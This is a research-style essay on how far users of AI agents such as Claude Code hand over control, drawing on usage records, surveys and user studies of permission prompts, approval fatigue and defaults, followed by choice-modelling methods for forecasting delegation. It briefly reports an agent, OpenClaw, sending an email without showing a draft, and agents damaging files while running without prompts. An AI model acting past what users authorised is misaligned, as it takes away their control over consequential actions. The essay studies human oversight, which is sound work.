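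*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) analysed 442 effect sizes from 163 studies and 82,078 participants. People favoured AI, with an effect size of 0.27, when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the task needed no personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans, with an effect size of 0.50. Appreciation of AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour.

Attitudes look too hostile to AI in one meta-analysis and too friendly in the other, but both results would make sense if behaviour were closer to neutral than attitudes. That could happen even if people's preferences were the same in both settings. Many behavioural measures record a single choice, which depends on mood, haste and chance as well as preference. This extra noise increases the standard deviation, so the same preference produces a smaller standardised effect. The problem of scale in choice models is similar,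 because noisier choices shrink the coefficients.

The ratio of −0.14 to −0.23, about 0.61, is too uncertain to use as a multiplier for survey results. The 95% confidence interval for the behavioural figure runs from about −0.30 to 0.02, so even if the −0.23 were exact, the right factor could be 1.3 or zero. The studies with behavioural measures also differed from the others in their tasks and participants, so the ratio isn't a before-and-after comparison of the same people.

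Individual studies vary far more than these averages suggest. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −1.20 and 0.78. Even for the tasks on which people favoured AI, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80% prediction interval from −0.14 to 0.67 after removing outliers, so some studies of such tasks should find aversion. Aversion has also weakened over time. The average effect in Zehnle and colleagues' data was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020. Their newest articles date from 2023, before most people could use an AI agent.

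Above all, both meta-analyses measure whether people prefer AI to humans, not how much control they want to keep over either. A traveller may prefer an AI agent to a human one and still insist on approving every booking either makes.

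## How much control users of deployed AI agents hand over

People who use an AI agent for their own work decide how closely to supervise it, and the company that runs the agent can record what they do. These records cover far more people than any experiment, and the users' choices have real consequences for them. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and cover one product, its coding agent Claude Code. They show that many users stop approving individual actions, but they are weaker evidence of how much control those users want.

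### What the records measure

An agent's permission setting is the most direct measure of how much control its user hands over. In mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August article announcing a new default for the product. But people who skip the prompts may still supervise the agent in other ways. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 73.9% said they manually review the changes an agent makes. The 25% also combines sessions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can do little harm, with sessions on computers with access to customer data, where it can do a lot.

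Users can also hand over more control than they realise. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python program. A Python program can do almost anything, so Anthropic considers such a rule essentially equivalent to allowing every command, though a user who wrote it to save a few clicks may have meant to allow only a single tool.

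Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weak evidence of how much control they hand over, because most prompts are probably for harmless actions. If one prompt in a hundred should be refused, a user who reads every prompt will approve 99% of them, and a user who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. The rate also excludes sessions without prompts, in which users have handed over the most control.

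Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that the user wants a change, and people who ask for a plan probably intend to discuss it. Still, the contrast with prompts to approve individual commands fits how users and the agent divide decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to attribute each meaningful decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. If people mainly want to decide what the agent does, approving individual commands gives them control over how it does the work, which they care about less.

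People interrupt agents for many reasons, so an interruption is not always a sign of close supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions in Claude Code. In 32%, the user wanted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

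Running time is even harder to interpret. The median turn, which lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops, took about 45 seconds. The minimum length of the longest 0.1% of turns rose from about 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026. Users may have trusted the agent more or given it harder tasks. A faster model would shorten turns even if users gave the agent just as much control.

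None of these measures transfers easily from one product to another. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most commercial agents show the user the raw command, but some ask only whether to allow the action, without giving context. An approval rate of 97% would mean even less for an agent that doesn't tell users what they are approving.

### Experience and auto-approval

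The best-known figures come from Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without any manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

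Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each action in advance. This is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions may come from the settings. A user who gets approval prompts can stop an action by refusing it, whereas a user without them has to interrupt the agent. The study doesn't combine refusals and interruptions, so it can't show whether experienced users intervene more or less overall.

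Interruptions also remain fairly rare. In *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the news site The Decoder concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". A typical session has about four turns. If each turn had the same independent chance of an interruption, the share of sessions with at least one would rise from 19% (1 − 0.95⁴) to 31% (1 − 0.91⁴) for experienced users.

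The increase in auto-approval may reflect which users kept using Claude Code, rather than individual users changing their minds. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study 152 days later, so someone had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750. The figures for beginners include these heavy users, but also people who gave up after a week.

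Suppose a tenth of new users are enthusiasts who auto-approve 42% of their sessions from the first day, and the rest auto-approve 18%. The average for beginners is then about 20% (0.1 × 42% + 0.9 × 18%). If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 42%, even though no user's rate has changed. The real increase probably comes partly from enthusiasts staying longer and partly from individual users auto-approving more. Anthropic calls it "a steady accumulation of trust", but it would have to follow the same users over time to confirm that.

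Skill may matter as well as trust. In the study of 400,000 sessions, a model rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. The agent typically took about five actions after a prompt from a novice and about 12 after a prompt from an expert. Experts may give instructions that an agent can follow for longer, so they may hand over more work without being any more willing to give up control.

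Anthropic acknowledges that the autonomy study covers only one provider and that people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software engineering. Programmers can test code and compare versions before they release anything, so they can let the agent finish before checking its work. In fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to let agents act without approval.

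### Habit and fatigue

Habit, fatigue, the product's default or an employer's rules could also lead people to approve an agent's actions or leave its prompts off, so this behaviour isn't necessarily a revealed preference for agents that act alone.

The strongest evidence on habit and fatigue comes from an experiment in Anthropic's August article. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The other 910 had no reason to want the command to run, so their approval shows inattention rather than a preference for giving the agent more freedom.

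Anthropic published this result to justify its plan to replace permission prompts with automated checking for many users, so it had an interest in showing that people review prompts badly. The article reports that the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own projects. Someone whose own database was at risk might read more carefully, so 13.6% may well understate how often real users would notice.

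Salerno and colleagues report similar results from an independent study in which 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Those who could write standing rules in advance mostly chose to have the agent ask them, but many then approved actions they should have refused. A choice experiment might have predicted their rules correctly and still given a misleading picture of what the agent would be allowed to do.

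Some users say they approve AI agents' permission requests with little scrutiny. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of only 16 AI agent users, 13 said they press "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts.

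Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything out of habit. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher system privileges. The testers' results cast doubt on whether they always do, but people evidently pay more attention to some decisions than to others.

Within a single session, the testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early on, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, but it could also be because testers who approved everything quickly got through more prompts, so careless testers saw a disproportionate share of the late commands.

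A tired user may approve a command without reading it, so we can't tell from her click what she thinks of that command. But if she turns the prompts off because they take too much time, she shows that she prefers no prompts to that many. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Someone in that position might be happy to approve one action an hour.

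*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites a figure from Anthropic that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cuts the number of permission prompts by 84%. A session with 100 prompts would then have 16, and a user who would bypass all 100 might read those 16. Similarly, if the travel agent let people choose only between 208 requests a year and none, its usage records couldn't show how many would choose to approve only spending, which would mean 52 requests a year.

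The available options clearly affect what people do. In *Options, Not Clicks*, participants granted limited-scope permissions 3.5 times as often with the researchers' interface as with the comparison interface. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file damage, 80 of which involved users who had let the agent act without prompts. It attributes their choice to decision fatigue, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. People who report damage aren't typical users, so the 80 cases can't show how common this motive is, but they do show that turning off prompts isn't necessarily a sign of trust.

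### The change of default

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on several paid plans, replacing permission prompts with automated checks. Users who had already set their own default kept it. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through other companies' cloud services still had to turn auto mode on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change their default soon afterwards. By December, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode by default, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

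The share of users who switched back would show how many objected strongly enough to act. Anthropic's August announcement came too early to include that figure, and an October update doesn't give it either. Even with it, the share of users who want auto mode would remain uncertain. Suppose 20% of users had turned auto mode on before it became the default, and 85% were using it afterwards. If nobody's preferences changed, 20% chose it when it was off by default, and 15% rejected it when it was on by default. The other 65% kept the default both times. The share who prefer auto mode could be anywhere between 20% and 85%.

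Users can switch modes with a single keyboard shortcut, so the effort of changing back can't explain why many people would stay with the default. An in-product notice told them about the change, but some will have dismissed it as they dismiss prompts, and others may have assumed Anthropic knew best. A default can act as a recommendation, especially when the company that sets it says it is safer.

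Users who had set a different default themselves may have seen a one-time question asking whether to switch to auto mode. Their answers would be unusually useful to researchers because each user chose between two settings, as in a choice experiment, and then had to work with the one they chose. These users wouldn't represent all users, since people who change their settings tend to have stronger views about them.

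Records from before the change are better evidence of preference, because users then had to take a deliberate step to work without prompts. But users in the 25% of sessions that bypassed prompts may still have wanted some checks, particularly before auto mode existed.

The new default also makes figures hard to compare over time. In a session with full auto-approve, nobody had to approve the agent's actions. Auto mode removes most approval prompts, but another model can block an action or have the agent ask the user. If Anthropic counted both as sessions without manual approval, the total would jump in August even if no user had become more willing to leave an agent unchecked.

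The new default may suit some people less well than the old one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier article that put the approval rate at 93%, acknowledges that automated checking is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. A careful reviewer who keeps auto mode because she hasn't thought about it has less control than she would choose, but usage records don't distinguish her from someone who gave up control willingly.

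### Employer rules

Many users don't choose their own settings. Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation or disable auto mode. The health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. If they all kept it, 550 people would appear in the records as working without routine prompts, even though management chose that default.

Employers may push people to delegate more or less than they would choose. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026), an article on the technology site eWeek, reports on a survey of AI engineers with 1,053 responses. Among teams that used agents, 65% let them write data only with a human involved, and 25% let them write data with full autonomy. A programmer on one of the stricter teams might be glad to drop the approvals but have no say. Usage records understate such people's willingness to delegate.

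Whether people use agents at all also depends heavily on where they work. *From Asking to Doing*, an article from Wharton Human-AI Research, reports that fewer than 1% of consumers use agentic tools like OpenAI's coding agent Codex, compared with 17% of people inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. It attributes the gap mainly to how much organisations support the technology. OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, since they build the product and probably like it more than most people do. The figures also measure only how many people use agents, not how much control they hand over.

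The same person may behave differently at work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8% said they are more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. Their employers may require it, or they may have more to lose. A company could help separate employer rules from personal preferences by comparing usage records from accounts whose owners control their own settings with records from accounts managed by an administrator. The most informative records would come from people who were free to choose and didn't choose the default.

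### Survey answers and usage records

Programmers provide the closest thing to a direct comparison between what people say and what they do. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a late-April survey of 1,100 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Anthropic collected its June figures weeks later.

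| Source | Unit | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | People | Rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot | 63% |
| Stack Overflow | People | Block agents from making unapproved system changes | 60% |
| Anthropic | Sessions | Start with permission prompts bypassed | 25% |
| Anthropic | People | Have bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

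The 63% is a share of people and the 25% is a share of sessions, so the 25% doesn't establish that most programmers keep agents under control, though both figures seem to suggest it. Suppose 100 users start 2,000 sessions in a week and bypass the prompts in 500 of them. Ten heavy users could account for all 500 if each bypassed the prompts in 50 sessions. Or all 100 users could bypass the prompts in a quarter of their sessions.

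Anthropic's finding that 62% of users have switched off at least some prompts is compatible with the survey, in which most respondents say they rarely or never use autopilot. If 62% of people have tried autopilot and 37% use it more than rarely, then 25% have tried it but rarely use it, and 38% have never used it. The 62% also includes people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a single kind of command, and few of them would call that autopilot.

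The word "autopilot" is also ambiguous. A programmer who bypasses the prompts but watches the agent and interrupts it when necessary could honestly say that she never lets it run on autopilot. Anthropic would count her session among those with prompts bypassed, and Stack Overflow would count her among the 63%. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

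The 63% who rarely or never let agents run on autopilot may include people who don't use agents at all. In the same survey, 59% of respondents used agents at work and 41% did not. Stack Overflow attributes the 63% to "technologists" and doesn't say whether it left out the non-users. If it counted all of them as people who never use autopilot, only 22 of every 59 agent users (37%) would rarely or never let agents run on autopilot, and most would do so more often.

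The samples also differ. Among respondents who used a single agent, 65% used GitHub Copilot and 50% used Claude Code, so many of their answers concern a product that Anthropic's records don't cover. Our World in Data warns that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part and aren't a random sample of developers. The same is probably true of this smaller survey.

The comparison therefore neither confirms nor refutes the survey. A better question would be "In how many of your last ten Claude Code sessions did you turn off all permission prompts?" Anthropic could compare the answers with the same people's records to see whether programmers describe their past behaviour accurately. Testing a forecast would also require asking them about future sessions.

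### Other providers and other kinds of work

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) uses Codex records to measure how much work people hand over, with a model estimating how long each requested task would take a person. By May 2026, 80.6% of sampled individual users had made at least one request estimated to take a person more than half an hour, and 25.6% had made one estimated to take more than eight hours. These figures don't measure which approvals users kept, since a user could approve every step of an eight-hour task or none of them.

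Among OpenAI's own staff, the heaviest 1% of users regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running several agents at once. Nobody can watch 60 hours of work in 24 hours, so these users must have left most of it without continuous supervision, though they may still have checked the results. OpenAI also reports that the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, but it gives no separate figures on how they supervise the agent.

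Anthropic has broader records from companies that build their own agents on its models. In a sample of nearly a million actions by these agents, about half were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions. Anthropic treats this as an upper limit because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are weak evidence of users' preferences, since the company that builds an agent often decides whether users can approve its actions.

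*Assistant or Actor?*, the study of students who used the general-purpose agent OpenClaw, provides the best available evidence for everyday tasks. It first asked 64 students at Virginia Tech how much control they prefer when they delegate to automated systems. Of these, 42% were comfortable sharing control, 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help, 6% wanted to delegate fully, and 5% wanted full manual control.

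Twenty of the students, all studying computer science, then used OpenClaw for five tasks in a session of about 45 minutes. None had used it before. After each task, they rated their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
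| Recommend one of three internships | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check whether an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing a draft, and all 20 students mentioned this when asked what had been confusing or risky, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student had told the agent to send the email as soon as it was written, but still thought the agent should have paused for a person to review it. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that users regret an action because they hadn't authorised it, even if the agent did it well.

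Higher stakes alone don't explain the result. Submitting the wrong assignment could affect a student's grade, but the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it. With the email, the agent took the final step by sending it to another person. The tasks differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show whether irreversibility, having a recipient or the lack of a preview mattered most.

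A general question about control, asked before use, could not have captured these differences. A student who says she is comfortable sharing control might let the agent search her files freely but insist on approving every email. A choice experiment about a general-purpose agent should therefore name the task or let respondents choose different approval rules for different tasks. The students' answers resemble those in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, where many people wanted an agent to do much of the work while they made the final decisions.

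But the ratings after use are still stated preferences, because the students didn't choose a permission setting. They also worked with a test account and invented documents. The published averages can't show whether the students who had asked for more control beforehand wanted more approvals afterwards. The students' strong reaction to the email came after a single surprise. After approving a hundred good drafts, a student might stop reading them, as many programmers seem to do with commands, or might keep reading because a sent email is harder to undo than a file edit.

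## Turning survey choices into a forecast of delegation

Suppose the company that sells the travel agent wants to know how many users would let the agent act alone if the company added a 24-hour undo window. Usage records can't show this because no user has had the window yet. Survey respondents answered questions about the window, but their answers had no consequences for them. To make the forecast, the researcher first reduces the bias in the survey data, then adjusts the model until it reproduces what current users do, and finally adds influences that the survey left out, such as the default setting.

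### Reducing bias in the answers

The second part of *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani and colleagues, reviews 56 tests of ten remedies for this bias. It concludes that most of them help but no single one is a complete solution, and advises researchers to choose remedies that suit the likely causes of bias. About half the tests compared the survey answers with more realistic choices. In the rest, researchers only checked whether the remedy changed the answers, usually by lowering what people said they would pay, and counted that as a success because people normally overstate the amount.

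Giving people time to think can make their survey answers less accurate. Tilley and colleagues asked people in Africa how much money they would need to take part in a public hygiene programme. Those who had time to think asked for less than those who answered at once. Real take-up then showed that both groups had asked for too little, and those who had time to think were further off.

The most common remedy is cheap talk. Before the choice questions, researchers use a short text to tell respondents that people often answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, explain why, and ask them to choose as they would in real life. Penn and Hu combined 67 studies in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019) and found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20% on average. A 20% cut would lower the travel survey's $18 to $14.40, but if the survey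 overstated the value threefold, the real figure would be $6.

Xhakollari and colleagues found 12 choice experiments that tested cheap talk and published the script. Three found that it worked, four had mixed results and five found that it didn't work. One of those five found no hypothetical bias for the script to correct.

A standard script would be wrong for a survey about control, because it usually warns that people overstate what they would pay. One script that Xhakollari and colleagues reprint says that 80% of respondents in a study said they would buy a product but only 43% did. Someone who reads this before choosing between approval rules has a reason to play down how much approval is worth to her, and nobody knows whether surveys overstate or understate that. A neutral script could read:

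> People sometimes choose differently in a survey than in real life. In a survey, you don't have to answer the agent's requests, pay its monthly price or sort out a wrong booking. Please choose the agent you would want if you had to do all three.

The effect of such a text can fade as respondents work through the questions. Alemu and Olsen instead reminded people before every question that they could choose none of the products, which reduced or removed the bias in how they valued features of novel foods. The travel survey could likewise remind respondents before every question that they can keep booking their own trips.

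Another remedy is a consequentiality script, which tells respondents that their answers will count. In theory, respondents who care about the result do best to answer truthfully if they believe their answers may affect both what is offered and what they pay. Economists call such a question incentive-compatible. However, Zawojska and colleagues found that people would pay more for renewable energy if they believed the survey would influence policy, and less if they believed they would have to pay.

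The travel company could truthfully tell respondents that it will use their answers to decide which approval rules to build. Saying that it will use them to set prices would be unwise, because respondents could then gain by understating how much they value approval.

Respondents have more reason to choose carefully if a choice binds them. The researcher could give each respondent $30, draw one question at random after the survey, and provide the agent she chose in that question for a month. She would pay the agent's price out of the $30 and keep the rest. Since she doesn't know which question will count, she should answer each one as if it will. The researcher can supply the approval rule and pay for refunds during the undo window, but can't order an agent that makes exactly five errors in 100 bookings. The researcher would therefore have to draw only from questions about agents that exist,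 and should tell respondents so. A cheaper version, called real talk, tells respondents that they will make a real choice between similar products after the survey.

Researchers can also ask how sure respondents are of each choice, for example on a scale from 0 to 10, and then count an unsure yes as a no. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, report strong evidence that this adjustment can remove hypothetical bias completely, or even overcorrect for it. The method suits the question of whether someone would use an agent at all. If 54% say they would and a third of them are unsure, the forecast falls to 36%.

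Recoding unsure answers as "no" suits a choice between approval rules less well, because neither option is a "no". If the researcher recoded every unsure answer as "asks before every action", the forecast would exaggerate how cautious people are. Beck and colleagues compared three ways to use certainty answers and concluded that choosing the wrong one can increase the bias. For approval rules, it is safer to keep the original answers and allow the model a smaller scale parameter for unsure respondents.

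Choice matching, a newer method, rewards honesty without providing the product. *A Choice Matching Approach for Discrete Choice Analysis* (Cerroni, Derbyshire and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to use it in a choice experiment, on ready meals. Respondents make their choices, then predict what the others chose, and earn more the closer their predictions are. The researcher draws one question to determine the payment and, with some probability, replaces a respondent's prediction for it with the average prediction of everyone who made the same choice.

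A respondent in the travel survey might prefer the agent that acts alone and expect 40% of the others to choose it. If she falsely chooses the agent that asks, her payment may depend on the average prediction of the people who chose that one. They might predict that perhaps 20% will choose the agent that acts alone, which she thinks is wrong. Choosing honestly puts her in the group whose predictions she expects to be closest to the truth. This works only if people who make the same choice have similar beliefs about everyone else.

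In Cerroni and colleagues' experiment, choice matching didn't make the estimates more valid, though it could make them more precise. It also can't help a respondent who doesn't know how she will feel after forty prompts.

For people who already use an agent, it may be best to base the questions on their own experience. The researcher describes a user's current agent, with its real price and number of requests, and asks whether she would switch to one that differs in a few respects. Chiu and Guevara tested this approach with commuters. An ordinary survey understated how much commuters valued their time. Questions based on their real journeys gave values statistically indistinguishable from those based on real choices, and predicted other real choices better than the ordinary survey did.

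The travel survey could reasonably use the neutral script, the repeated reminder and a certainty question about using an agent at all, plus a binding draw if the budget allows. The researcher should leave out the script and reminder for a random part of the sample to test whether they change the answers.

### Calibrating the model to real choices

Even a careful survey may get the shares wrong. Suppose the travel agent is on sale without an undo window, all three approval rules cost the same, and records show that 40% of users choose "acts alone". The survey model predicted 18.9%. The simplest calibration leaves the surveyed coefficients as they are and changes only that option's alternative-specific constant. The change is the logarithm of the real odds divided by the predicted odds:

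ln[(0.40 / 0.60) / (0.189 / 0.811)] ≈ 1.05

The utility of the agent that acts alone rises from −0.6 to about 0.45, and the model now reproduces the 40% share. In the survey, the undo window added 0.5 to this agent's utility, which multiplies the odds that someone chooses it by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The odds rise from 0.67 to 1.10, and the predicted share from 40% to 52.4%.

| Share choosing "acts alone" | Survey model | Calibrated | Calibrated, window has half its surveyed effect |
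|---|---|---|---|
| No undo window | 18.9% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 24-hour undo window | 27.8% | 52.4% | 46.1% |

The window adds 12.4 percentage points in the calibrated model and 8.9 in the original one. Its effect on utility is the same in both, but a given change in utility changes more people's choices when they are more evenly divided. The last column shows the forecast if the window matters half as much in real life as in the survey. The researcher can't use the 40% figure to determine which column is right, because it comes entirely from users without the window.

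The correction of 1.05 exceeds the difference of 0.9 that the survey found between asking before spending and acting alone. If the correction reflects what people want, they would on average pay $3 a month to avoid having to approve the agent's spending ((0.45 − 0.3) / 0.05). If it only reflects a default that people haven't changed, approval could still be worth the original $18. Both explanations fit the 40% equally well, so a company that calibrates its model this way shouldn't use the new constant to decide what users value.

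Joint estimation also uses real choices to check the coefficients. The researcher estimates one model on both sets of data, assuming that people weigh the attributes in the same way in both settings but that the scale may differ:

Real choices: U = βx + c(real) + ε

Survey choices: U = μβx + c(survey) + ε

Here x stands for the attributes, β for their coefficients and c for the constants, which can differ between the two settings. The parameter μ is the scale of the survey choices relative to that of the real choices, which is set to 1. The software searches for the values that maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods.

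*Influence of High-Speed Railway System on Inter-city Travel Behavior in Vietnam* (2018) uses a model of this kind, with some attributes common to both sets of data and others specific to one. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026) adds an option that only the survey offered, a category of e-scooters and shared electric bikes. A model of delegation could likewise include an approval rule that no company sells yet. The Canadian study then tested its joint models on real choices with the scale set to 1, which is also the right scale for forecasting real delegation.

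Suppose the travel company offers random discounts and finds that each extra dollar lowers utility by 0.025, half as much as in the survey. If scale explains the difference, μ is 2. The real effect of the undo window is then 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, and the forecast is 46.1%, as in the last column of the table.

But the price coefficient alone can't show that scale is the reason. Real users may care less about price than the respondents did, and the window could still have its full effect. The researcher needs at least one more attribute that varies in both sets of data, such as the error rate. If its coefficient is also half as large in the real data, a difference in scale is the likely explanation. If it isn't, the model should allow a different price coefficient in each setting, because forcing the two to be equal would distort the other estimates.

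A survey of 376 people with 12 questions each yields 4,512 choices, while a company may have millions of usage records. In a joint model, the records will then largely determine every shared coefficient, and any errors from defaults or from users who never looked at the menu will affect those coefficients too. The researcher should compare the joint estimates with those from the survey alone.

Haghani and colleagues report that survey choices and real choices tend to imply similar trade-offs between attributes but often differ in scale and market shares. Joint estimation, which fits one model to both kinds of data, can correct these differences. Joint models did better than survey-only models in most of the studies Haghani and colleagues cite. Buckell and Hess corrected the scale and constants in a study of smoking, which changed the forecasts substantially. The main obstacle to joint estimation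 is that data on real choices are often unavailable, particularly for new products.

### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration doesn't help if the survey has ranked the attributes wrongly. The travel company might have to choose between adding an undo window and cutting the price of the agent that acts alone by $5. According to the survey, the window adds 0.5 to utility and the discount adds 0.25 (5 × 0.05). If the discount really does add 0.25 but the window adds only 0.1, because few users notice a wrong booking within a day, then the survey has ranked the two changes in the wrong order.

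| Share choosing "acts alone" | Calibrated forecast | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 24-hour undo window | 52.4% | 42.4% |
| $5 discount | 46.1% | 46.1% |

If the company wants more people to use this agent, it will build the window, even though the discount would have attracted more users. The company could not have detected this mistake by checking the model against current behaviour, because the two matched perfectly.

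When a model covers three approval rules, the researcher can adjust two constants to reproduce any shares of users choosing each rule exactly. A perfect fit after calibration is therefore not evidence that the model will predict how users respond to the next change. To test that, the researcher has to calibrate the model on one period or group of users and predict the choices in another, where something such as the price is different.

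Calibrating to overall shares also can't show whether the model correctly predicts who uses each agent. The constant rises by 1.05 for everyone, even if all the users the model failed to predict for the agent that acts alone are beginners. If the company cares about unreviewed bookings by beginners, it needs separate records for that group.

### Defaults, learning, capability and employers

A single constant represents everything the survey left out as a fixed part of an option's appeal. This works only while those factors stay the same, and for AI agents the default, users' experience, the agent's abilities and employers' rules can all change within months.

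The default needs its own term. A simple model assumes that a share d of users keep whatever setting they are given, and that the rest choose as the survey model predicts. If "acts alone" is the default, its total share is

d + (1 − d) × (share among those who choose)

Given the survey's 18.9%, a total of 40% implies that d, the share of people who never look at the settings, is about 26%. This model fits the records as well as the model with the higher constant does. With an undo window, its forecast for acting alone is 46.6% instead of 52.4%, because the window doesn't affect the people who never look. If the company then makes "asks before every action" the default, its forecast falls to 20.6%, while the model with the higher constant still predicts 52.4%.

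To estimate d, the company needs records of choices from the same menu under at least two defaults, preferably assigned at random. In this model, d is the share of people who choose "acts alone" when it is the default minus the share who choose it when it isn't. If people who look at the settings also take the default as a recommendation, the model can add some utility to the default option, but the company must also vary something else, such as the price, to separate the two effects.

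To model how users learn with use, the researcher can estimate the chance that a user changes her setting in a given week. This chance could depend on how many prompts she has answered, how many errors she has seen, and a personal term for how cautious she was at the start. The survey can supply the share of users at each setting in the first week, but only repeated observations of the same users can show how their choices change.

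*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. It reports that people approved the code more often in their later reviews than in their earlier ones. Because the study compares each person's later reviews with their own earlier ones, the rise can't be explained by lenient reviewers staying longer. But the agents may have improved during the period, so that more of their code deserved approval.

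To separate learning from changes in the agent's capability, the researcher needs to know which version each user had and how many errors it made. If a company releases a new version to some users first, the researcher can compare them with equally experienced users who still have the old one. Nargund and colleagues cite longitudinal studies in which people became more willing to delegate as AI improved.

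The model can account for an agent's capability through the rate at which people turn prompts back on. Suppose that each week, 5% of users with prompts turn them off and 10% of users without prompts see a serious error. Of those who see one, 20% turn prompts back on, compared with 1% of the others. In total, 2.9% of users without prompts turn them back on each week, so the share without prompts eventually settles at 63% (5 / 7.9). If a new version makes serious errors half as common, that share rises to 72%, even though people respond to errors as before. This forecast can fail if people give a better agent riskier tasks.

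The forecast needs a separate model of employers because they decide which settings their employees can choose. Suppose 30% of users work for firms that forbid the agent to act alone, 10% work for firms that require it, and the rest are free to decide. If 40% of the free users let the agent act alone, the total share of users who do so is 34% (10% + 0.6 × 40%). The researcher can estimate the 40% from accounts without restrictions, but needs administrators' settings for the other two figures. To forecast how those two figures will change, it makes more sense to survey administrators than employees. The forecast also needs a wide margin of error, since one large employer can change the setting for thousands of people in a day.

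### A direct test

Nobody appears to have given people a choice experiment about AI agents and then recorded which settings the same people chose for a real one. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* collected only stated preferences. According to *PrivacySIM* (2026), participants in that study imagined training a personal assistant in 2049 and decided which data it could share with which apps. Their answers varied between people and, for the same person, between situations, so a test comparing stated and real choices should cover more than one kind of task.

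The closest to a direct test is Ting Yan's study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Before supervising an agent through a simulated day, its 113 participants considered eight example actions and said whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never do each one. When participants then decided whether to approve each action themselves, the outcomes matched their earlier answers 75% of the time. How good that match is depends on how often a simple guess would have been right.

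Participants who wrote standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the resulting requests that went beyond the agent's task. The study wasn't a choice experiment, though. It took about 11 minutes on average and put no real money or messages at risk.

A decisive study would use an agent that people need often. A shopping agent would be better than a travel-booking agent, because even someone who travels every two weeks would book only four trips in eight weeks. Participants would link the agent to their own shopping accounts and receive a monthly budget. They would keep whatever they didn't spend, so a wrong order would cost them money, but a spending limit would keep their losses small.

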